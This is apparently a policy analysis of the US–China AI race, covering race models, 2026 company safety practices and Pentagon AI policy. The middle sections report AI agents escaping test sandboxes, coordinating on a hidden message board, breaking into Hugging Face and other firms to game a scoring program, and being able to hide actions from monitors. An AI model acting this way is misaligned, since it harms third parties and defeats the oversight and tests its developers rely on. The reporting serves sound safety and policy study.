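Suppose an American company made AI research self-sustaining while Chinese companies were about 8 ECI points behind, roughly the current gap. If American progress then sped up fourfold for six months while Chinese progress stayed at 14 points a year, the gap would grow to about 29 points. That is almost twice the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and Chinese companies would need about two years at that pace to cover it.

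A gap that big could be decisive if the new abilities were useful outside AI laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI might improve rapidly at narrow, easily checked tasks without getting much better at the rest of the economy's work. Narrow skills could still give a country a large advantage in hacking, because a computer can check whether an attack works, but they would help less in factories or hospitals. RAND's *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) argues that AI-driven breakthroughs spread rapidly to rivals, so the American government has little time to turn each one into better defences or military strength.

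The gap would fade if the acceleration was brief and the methods behind it leaked. Chinese companies could then copy in months what American models had discovered, much as they copied reasoning models after o1. They would also catch up faster if they got more chips. Domestic politics could also slow the United States, where local opposition helped stop at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

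Even a long monopoly may not be decisive. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but in that time it failed to persuade the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan, a US proposal for international control of atomic energy.

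## What game theory says about safety in a race

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader gives up some of it to work on safety. Testing a model, fixing its faults and delaying its release take time, engineers and chips that a company could otherwise use to build a stronger model. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain how rivals affect this trade-off between safety and speed.

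### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so more safety lowers its score, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

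A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins, with a safety level of

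s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. The leader is as careful as it can be without giving the second team a reason to overtake it.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, so the risk of disaster is 40%. Its score is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, which the follower could match by cutting its own safety to 0.3. Winning that way would be worth 0.3 to the follower. Losing is also worth 0.3, because the leader's AI works 60% of the time and the follower then gets 0.5. If the leader raised its safety to 0.7, the follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.4, which would be worth more to it than the 0.35 it could expect from losing.

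With a lead of 0.5, the leader could be completely safe without being overtaken. That supports the Western strategy, but the formula gives the follower's enmity as much weight as the lead, so halving that enmity does as much good as doubling the lead. If chip controls widened the American lead by a fifth but made Beijing a third more hostile to an American victory, the United States would have to be less careful than before.

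Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when chance sets the teams' capabilities. If each capability can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity | Teams | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
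| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Greater enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is a race in which teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters much more to winning than cutting corners on safety. Only weak teams cut corners in such a race, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals.

Knowledge is dangerous in this model. The teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own.

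### Luck and secrecy

In a real race the stronger side sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for this in a model of two states. If one state's score is higher by d, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

where m measures how decisive a small advantage is. With a score 0.1 higher, a state wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 10, and over 99% if m is 50.

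More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety then greatly improves the chance of winning. If AI is an ongoing contest with no end point, as Anthropic believes, both countries can take more care. If recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into a permanent one, they would face much more pressure to sacrifice safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that openness isn't always harmful. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety sharply when they discover they are close. Secrecy is safer when enmity is high and the race is very decisive, while openness is safer when luck plays a larger part.

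The missile race of the 1950s is one historical example. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when Washington learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. This is good evidence that a country may race because it wrongly thinks it is behind, but weaker evidence that it will neglect safety, since the figures are for missiles, not accidents or skipped tests. Americans could make the same mistake about AI if they treat a popular Chinese model as proof that the race is tied.

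The model also gives some reason to doubt that a democracy will stay careful while racing an autocracy. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that autocracies care less about disasters than democracies do. A democracy then chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy, because the autocracy is less careful.

### When the follower gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) adds the option of waiting. In its model, two states gain technical knowledge over time, partly by luck. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely, but by then its rival may have won or caused a disaster.

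A simplified version of the follower's choice shows why a follower that is further behind has less reason to deploy early. In this version, a disaster does the follower 1 unit of harm, losing does it e units, and the follower will lose if it does nothing. If it deploys early, it has a 39% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster, and a 50% chance of losing without causing one. Its expected harm is then 0.11 + 0.5e, compared with e if it does nothing, so it deploys early if e is above 0.22. If it were so far behind that it had only a 1% chance of winning, with the same risk of disaster, it would deploy early only if e were above 0.92.

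In the full model, the follower may also catch up by waiting. If enmity is moderate or the follower isn't very capable, it waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. But if enmity is high and the follower is capable, it gambles while behind. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the follower can get the same performance from technology it understands better. A gambling follower can also make the leader reckless, since the leader may deploy early to end the race before the follower causes a disaster.

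A bigger lead is therefore not always safer. The Western strategy needs a lead that lets American developers relax without making China desperate. If enmity is high enough, there may be no such lead. Chinese companies are six or seven months behind and clearly capable. Pushing them back to 12 or 24 months could make them give up or take more risks. It's impossible to predict which from the model, because nobody knows how to convert a lead in months into a chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues also proved their result only for certain ranges of risk and rates of learning.

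Copying may make gambling less attractive than it is in the model, where each state learns independently. A Chinese company that expects to copy an American advance within months loses less by waiting. A successful crackdown on distillation would weaken this reason to wait.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) considers a deal in which the leader shares other discoveries if the follower gives up one kind of technology. When winning is very valuable, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and follower is within a certain range.

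*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players in a simplified game acted less safely when they fell behind, which gives some support to the idea of a desperate follower. If players had to choose between always being safe and always being unsafe, two unsafe players would be the only equilibrium until the maximum risk of disaster reached about 52%. From there to about 92%, two safe players would also be an equilibrium, so each player's choice would depend on what it expected of the other. The lower threshold is about 52% because, if no disaster happens, being unsafe against a safe rival brings about twice the payoff of both being safe. Two unsafe players can remain an equilibrium up to about 92% because being safe against an unsafe rival brings less than a tenth of the payoff of both being unsafe.

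### How safety research can backfire

Safety research lets states give up less to be careful, but it also makes powerful technology more tempting to use. Stafford and colleagues call the second effect risk compensation. In one of their examples, where enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead, both states avoid deploying the most powerful version if its risk of disaster is above about 20%. Below about 17%, both deploy it at every stage. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% therefore makes the race more dangerous overall, even though each deployment is safer, because both states now deploy the most powerful version.

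Large enough safety improvements reduce the total risk. Even small ones help if the states would have deployed the technology anyway, which is more likely when enmity is high. It is therefore hard to predict whether using a lead for safety research will make the world safer. The research might make a dangerous model safe, or it might make the model only safe enough that both states decide to use it despite the remaining risk.

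### Races inside a country

Both international models treat each state as a single actor, which leaves out the race among American companies. In Armstrong's formula, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, whatever that team's nationality. If an American company leads its nearest Chinese rival by 0.5 and another American company by 0.1, and enmity between every pair of teams is 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2. Without the American rival, it would be 1.

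This probably exaggerates the domestic problem. Armstrong and colleagues assumed the same enmity between every pair of teams, but an American company may mind losing to a domestic competitor much less than losing to a Chinese one, though it would lose customers and investors either way.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled a domestic race between three laboratories, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. It would take 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe, if a common rule set the share of computing power each laboratory could use to make models more capable, and that rule was chosen to maximise their joint payoff.

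Laboratories race because each gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the added danger. More laboratories make each one race harder, and if one slows down alone, the others only partly match it. If they kept racing, making every laboratory use a quarter of its computing power for safety, instead of a twentieth, would cut the risk only to about 54%.

These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of competition so that racing laboratories would choose to spend half their computing power on research. How much slowing down helps depends heavily on those choices. The argument for a common rule depends on them less, because a company loses less by slowing down if its competitors must do the same.

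But a common rule for American companies wouldn't bind Chinese ones. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models two countries, found that domestic limits could make the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but still raise the global risk if the follower kept racing. Competition with China therefore gives Washington a reason not to let American companies slow down together, even if that would make the race among them safer.

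Openness creates a similar conflict. In Gan's model, laboratories that immediately publish every discovery slow to the pace they would set if they coordinated, because none of them can get ahead. But published discoveries would also reach Chinese companies. American companies could instead share discoveries only with one another, though they would then have to prevent leaks from a larger group.

### If nobody wins outright

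Companies may have more reason to restrain themselves when a race has no single winner. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two firms that keep earning profits as their models improve and can slow down or speed up at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace. A disaster can happen only when the best model is ahead of that research, and a disaster ends both firms' profits.

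The firms' behavior depends on λ, the rate at which racing exposes them to disaster. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Pacing means advancing no faster than safety research. The firms can't sustain it if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β). If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times isn't. Between these two boundaries, both are equilibria. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

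In the middle range, a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one example, a leader facing a rival that never slows down gets 0.3448 for each unit of its current profit if it races from the start, and 0.3396 if it slows down for a while. The same leader would slow down if it expected its rival to stop racing after catching up.

In this equilibrium, the leader becomes safer by letting the follower catch up, and both firms then stay careful because they fear disaster and restarting the race. Fudenberg and Koh model companies, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. A Western government that insisted on keeping its lead couldn't make this bargain.

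Secrecy also makes restraint harder to sustain. If a company can develop better models for months before its rival sees them, it can build a larger lead before the rival responds. American companies already use their best models internally before releasing them.

Armstrong, Emery-Xu, Stafford and their colleagues all start by assuming that a disaster hurts every racer equally. Stafford and colleagues found that their main results still hold if the harm falls mainly on the state that deployed the technology. A follower may accept a danger to itself for a chance of winning. If the harm falls mostly on outsiders, such as the victims of a cyberattack, neither racer has much selfish reason to prevent it.

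### Whether unsafe AI also fails commercially

A race between companies is less dangerous if customers punish carelessness. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) argues that businesses using AI bear some of the costs when it goes wrong, so a developer can charge them more for a safer model. A commenter in the forum thread *ai arms race* objected to Armstrong's model on similar grounds, arguing that AI systems may need some kinds of safety to work in the real world at all. If so, developers don't always have to choose between safety and speed.

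*To regulate or not* (2019) allows for this by giving customers a chance to discover that a developer skipped safety and to reject its products. Suppose two companies share a market worth 10 in proportion to their speed. Safety costs 1, and skipping it doubles a company's speed. A company facing a careful rival earns 6.7 if it skips safety and 4 if it doesn't. But if customers have more than a 40% chance of catching it when it skips safety, it does better by being careful. The threshold would be higher if the winner of the race also got a large prize.

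Drug companies compete intensely but don't routinely compromise safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to regulators who must approve each drug, heavy liability for harm, and patients and doctors who prefer proven medicines. It argues that AI developers face much weaker versions of all three, partly because customers struggle to judge whether a model is safe.

Customers also don't bear all the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many of AI's harms fall on third parties, and that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose business to a less cautious competitor. A business has much more reason to pay extra for a model that won't delete its files than for one that won't help a stranger make a pathogen.

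## How AI companies have deployed under competition

Models of races predict that companies will cut back on safety under pressure, and the record of 2026 shows how far American companies did. Outsiders can judge a company by whether it tests a model before release, keeps to danger thresholds it set in advance, contains the model during tests, discloses accidents promptly, and withholds the model if it fails. American companies test their models extensively, and in the autumn of 2026 they held some back. They did worse at keeping to their thresholds, and much worse at containment.

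### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise to obey such thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level needed. Anthropic would pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models."

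In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unconditional pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, keeps that appendix. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) called the policy a voluntary framework and said it had learned a great deal about the policy's shortcomings.

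People still disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. In the forum thread *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic would pause on its own, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Another replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now consider all such company commitments worthless.

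There is a reasonable case for the change. If Anthropic paused alone, less careful companies might take the lead, and a promise protects nobody if the company would abandon it under pressure. But the new condition may rarely apply, because Anthropic's closest rival is American. In November 2026 OpenAI said that its newest model had beaten Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). With OpenAI so close, Anthropic, which judges the size of its own lead, might never consider that lead significant, however far behind the Chinese companies were.

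### The break-in at Hugging Face

The worst known containment failure happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities. It ran the models as agents, which can use software tools over many steps, and put each in a separate environment without internet access.

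Some agents escaped containment. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release drove most of the attack.

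The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but their messages show that they expected the scoring program to check how they got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check how the agents got their answers, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

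OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and several cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 5 July OpenAI took an internal service offline after the agents' activity had crashed it, and two days later it resumed the tests. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed an intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some of these signs and failed to act on others.

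OpenAI already had tools that might have prevented the attack. It used automated monitors to read models' written reasoning during much of training, but didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that adding the instructions and software used in ChatGPT can make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. These are OpenAI's own estimates, made in hindsight, and METR didn't check them.

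METR's report is more independent than OpenAI's but has limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says it noted any important removals, but admits it made some judgement calls so as not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

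### Breaches at other companies

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar failures at three more American companies. On 30 July, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, which it declined to name. In August, Meta's Muse model hacked another company. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that gave the model internet access during tests by Irregular, an outside security firm. In September, Google said Gemini had broken into three companies in May, in one case by guessing passwords.

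Four leading companies each had reason to test how well their models could hack, and each underestimated how hard it would be to keep those models inside the test. Since all four made the same kind of mistake within a few months, the fault is probably in common practice rather than one company's carelessness.

The companies varied in how openly they disclosed incidents. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack the day after discovering that it was involved, but did not publish a full account of the earlier warnings until 26 August. Google disclosed its break-ins after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Since July, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported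 that agents had also accessed government websites without permission.

### Pauses and withheld models

After the July break-in, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back work that they could have continued.

| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
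| Late September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Until 1 October |
| 28 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Scrapped, with a successor released on 17 November |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Early training of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI moved resources to safety work during the August pause, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI said the work had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

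The new defences soon failed. OpenAI had replaced the live internet with a stored copy of the web, but on 20 September a model found a way out through a configuration error, according to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI stopped training again and had teams of its own agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including ways to escape from the virtual machines meant to contain them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published three weeks after training resumed, describes the rebuilt defences.

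GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company withholding a model because of how it behaved. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It was more persistent than earlier models at completing tasks, but OpenAI wasn't satisfied that it would do only what users had authorised. The company went without a flagship release for seven weeks during what Bloomberg called a "heated battle" with Anthropic for business customers.

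OpenAI has also tightened its rules. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published the day it announced the delay, argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before it reaches customers. OpenAI wrote both rules itself and could loosen them, as Anthropic did with its pledge.

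Anthropic's latest delay is harder to interpret. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had moved the start of training from November to January and paused the general release of new advanced models. Other reports mention only one of these steps. Amodei described the training delay as proactive, not a response to a particular danger. The company is using the time to move engineers to safety work and build computing systems that better protect its models from theft. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones.

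*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. An extension would be better evidence of restraint than the first six weeks, because Anthropic would be acting on the result of a safety review.

Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some unreleased models were better than anything on the market at mathematics, science and AI research, but were harder to control in internal tests. Some may never reach the public, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Neither company has announced a general halt.

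### Was competition to blame?

There is little sign that fear of China caused the break-ins. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack describes ordinary errors by staff, who set impossible tasks, left monitors off and didn't pass on what they had seen. Competition may still have contributed, since a company in less of a hurry might have waited more than two days to restart its tests after agents compromised an internal service. But no published evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI restarted them because of a rival, and METR's investigation didn't cover the company's decisions.

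The timing of the companies' decisions also counts against a simple link with China. Most estimates put the American lead at six or seven months throughout 2026, so a change in the lead can't easily explain why Anthropic weakened its pledge in February or why OpenAI stopped training in August and September. In mid-July, some commentators even declared the race tied because of Moonshot's Kimi K3. A company mainly worried about China would have had good reason to speed up then, but OpenAI paused a month later, apparently influenced more by the shock of its own accident.

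Competition in general more clearly influenced the change to Anthropic's pledge. thezvi relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that attributed the change to competitive pressures, and calls that explanation oversimplified but not wrong. PC Gamer's headline attributed it to "everybody else" racing ahead, without distinguishing American competitors from Chinese ones.

Competition also makes AI companies reluctant to give outside evaluators access. They worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. This reluctance directly harms safety, and it would exist even if no Chinese company were close to the frontier.

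China appears most clearly as a reason not to stop altogether. Amodei was willing to slow down despite Chinese competition, but in the November essay that announced Anthropic's delay, he called a full halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

Slowing down may also hurt a company less than its executives fear. Anthropic's shares rose after it announced the delay, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, whereas a simple account of market pressure would predict a fall. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic had been on the stock market for only 11 days and share prices move for many reasons.

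### Chinese developers

In the most cited comparison of American and Chinese safeguards, from September 2025, CAISI found that a DeepSeek model was far easier to jailbreak than American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task.

These gaps are too large to dismiss, but CAISI tested only DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek has since released V4, and we cannot infer the refusal rates of V4, Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 from the older result. Most leading Chinese models are also open-weight, so users can remove their safeguards. An American company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse and add new filters.

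By Anthropic's count, few top Chinese laboratories had published safety evaluations by 2025. This makes their safety practices harder to check, though they may have run tests without publishing the results. Publishing also doesn't guarantee that a company is careful. OpenAI publishes far more about safety than most of its competitors, but its agents broke into Hugging Face.

The comparison also leaves out containment, where the American companies did worst in 2026. Much less is public about how Chinese companies isolate their models during tests, so outsiders can't tell whether they have had fewer break-ins, detected fewer or reported fewer. Their weaker models may have been easier to contain. If so, that advantage won't last, since OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon.

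The available evidence therefore supports the claim that American companies have made their products harder to misuse than DeepSeek had as of 2025, but not the broader claim that they develop AI more safely.

### Who can stop a release

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, assign an internal team to check those controls, hire an external auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties or penalties and puts no agency in charge, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*.

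The signatories also did not specify what the auditors must test or who may audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she would profit from stricter requirements. But her question is fair, because a company that can choose both its auditor and what the auditor tests can probably get a favourable report.

Officials have since added some deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire their auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees will "aim" to meet by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Missing a deadline might embarrass a company but wouldn't stop it from releasing a model.

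The government also has a voluntary process that Trump ordered in June for examining frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If officials found a danger, they could warn the company and perhaps put pressure on it in other ways, but the process doesn't let them block the release.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access to its systems, can learn much more than ordinary auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host them after Amodei called for pacing in September. In a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. The researchers found that agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

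As a condition of access, the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary of their findings, while OpenAI received a 61-page report. OpenAI could remove sensitive passages, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose the removals. They expect more transparency in future. But even an evaluator who could publish everything would have to rely on the company, the public or a government to act on the findings.

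State laws are binding but give states little direct control over releases. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, which can fine them up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Neither law requires companies to get approval before releasing a model, and fines of this size are trivial for companies worth a trillion dollars.

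Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine companies that don't comply up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. But the Commission doesn't approve models in advance, and it can only take them off the European market, so an American company could keep selling the same model at home.

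AI companies are still the only ones that routinely decide whether to release an American model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. A government veto over releases wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that led it. Amodei has since called for legally required risk assessments that also cover models used only inside companies.

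## How the US military has deployed AI

The US government has much more say over how its armed forces use AI than over when a company releases a model. The military's record is therefore a good test of whether a government that leads in AI will deploy it carefully.

A safe military system has to work while an enemy jams its signals, feeds it decoys or tries to hack it, and in places unlike those its engineers trained it for. A person has to judge whether to use force, and needs enough time and information to say no. Independent testers also have to evaluate the system, because the programme office buying it is under pressure to deliver on time.

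### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense adopted its main rule on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Picking out a particular formation of tanks counts as selecting a target, but sending a weapon to look for any tank of a certain model does not.

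Both kinds of weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for leaving this standard unclear. Some flexibility makes sense. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a salvo of missiles, so nobody can approve each shot, while a drone searching a town for gunmen leaves more time and puts more civilians at risk. But it's hard to show that anyone has broken an undefined standard. The directive also doesn't require a "human in the loop", which usually means a person approves each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase wasn't in the 2012 version, and it isn't in the 2023 version either.

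An autonomous weapon normally needs two senior reviews:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must all approve the weapon. They check that its design allows for human judgment, keeps attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and accounts for risks to people who aren't targets. They also check that test plans exist and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.
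2. Before troops can use the weapon, the under secretary for acquisition takes the research official's place and the three review it again. This time they look at test results under realistic conditions, whether operators can understand the controls, and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves.

A substantial change to the algorithms, mission or targets means starting again. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming objects under an operator's supervision. Human supervision doesn't prevent every error. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet during the invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen.

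The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need". Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* criticised the waiver and its lack of transparency. The directive's limited scope may matter more for frontier models. It doesn't cover cyber capabilities or systems that aren't weapons, so a model that reads intelligence reports and recommends targets to an officer is probably outside it.

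On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version had become public by early December, so the 2023 text still appears to be in force.

The US military has revised its targeting doctrine, the official guidance on choosing what to fire at. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes the unpublished revision, which was approved in April 2026. The revised doctrine anticipates a move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says faster wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against relying on AI without human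 oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously.

### Speed as official policy

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued its AI strategy on 9 January. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in it that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean that a system does what people intend, so Hegseth was accepting some risk that the military's AI systems would not.

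Hegseth wrote that the United States already leads its adversaries in adopting military AI, yet he gave the race with them as his reason to hurry. Supporters of the Western strategy expect a leader to use such an advantage to take more care.

The strategy calls for putting the latest commercial models on military networks within 30 days of their public release. That may be long enough to check a chatbot that drafts emails. But Directive 3000.09 requires tests after changes to a weapon's software, and a new model would be a very large change.

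Hegseth also told officials to eliminate "blockers" to several things, including testing and certification. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he saw testing as an obstacle too, though he could have meant that testing should face fewer obstacles. A new board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Directive 3000.09 isn't a statute, so the board could perhaps waive parts of it, though the directive gives that power to the deputy secretary.

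By then Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. In May 2025 he ordered its staff reduced from 94 to 46, saying a review had found redundant work. Congress created the office in 1983 to check whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and Directive 3000.09 relies on it to set test standards for autonomous weapons and judge whether major programmes meet them. The army, navy and air force still have their own test agencies, but these report to the same leaders who want the weapons.

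The next reorganisation also favours speed. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The officials setting it up wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the military buys in large numbers, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat is the most realistic test, but any faults it reveals can harm soldiers and civilians.

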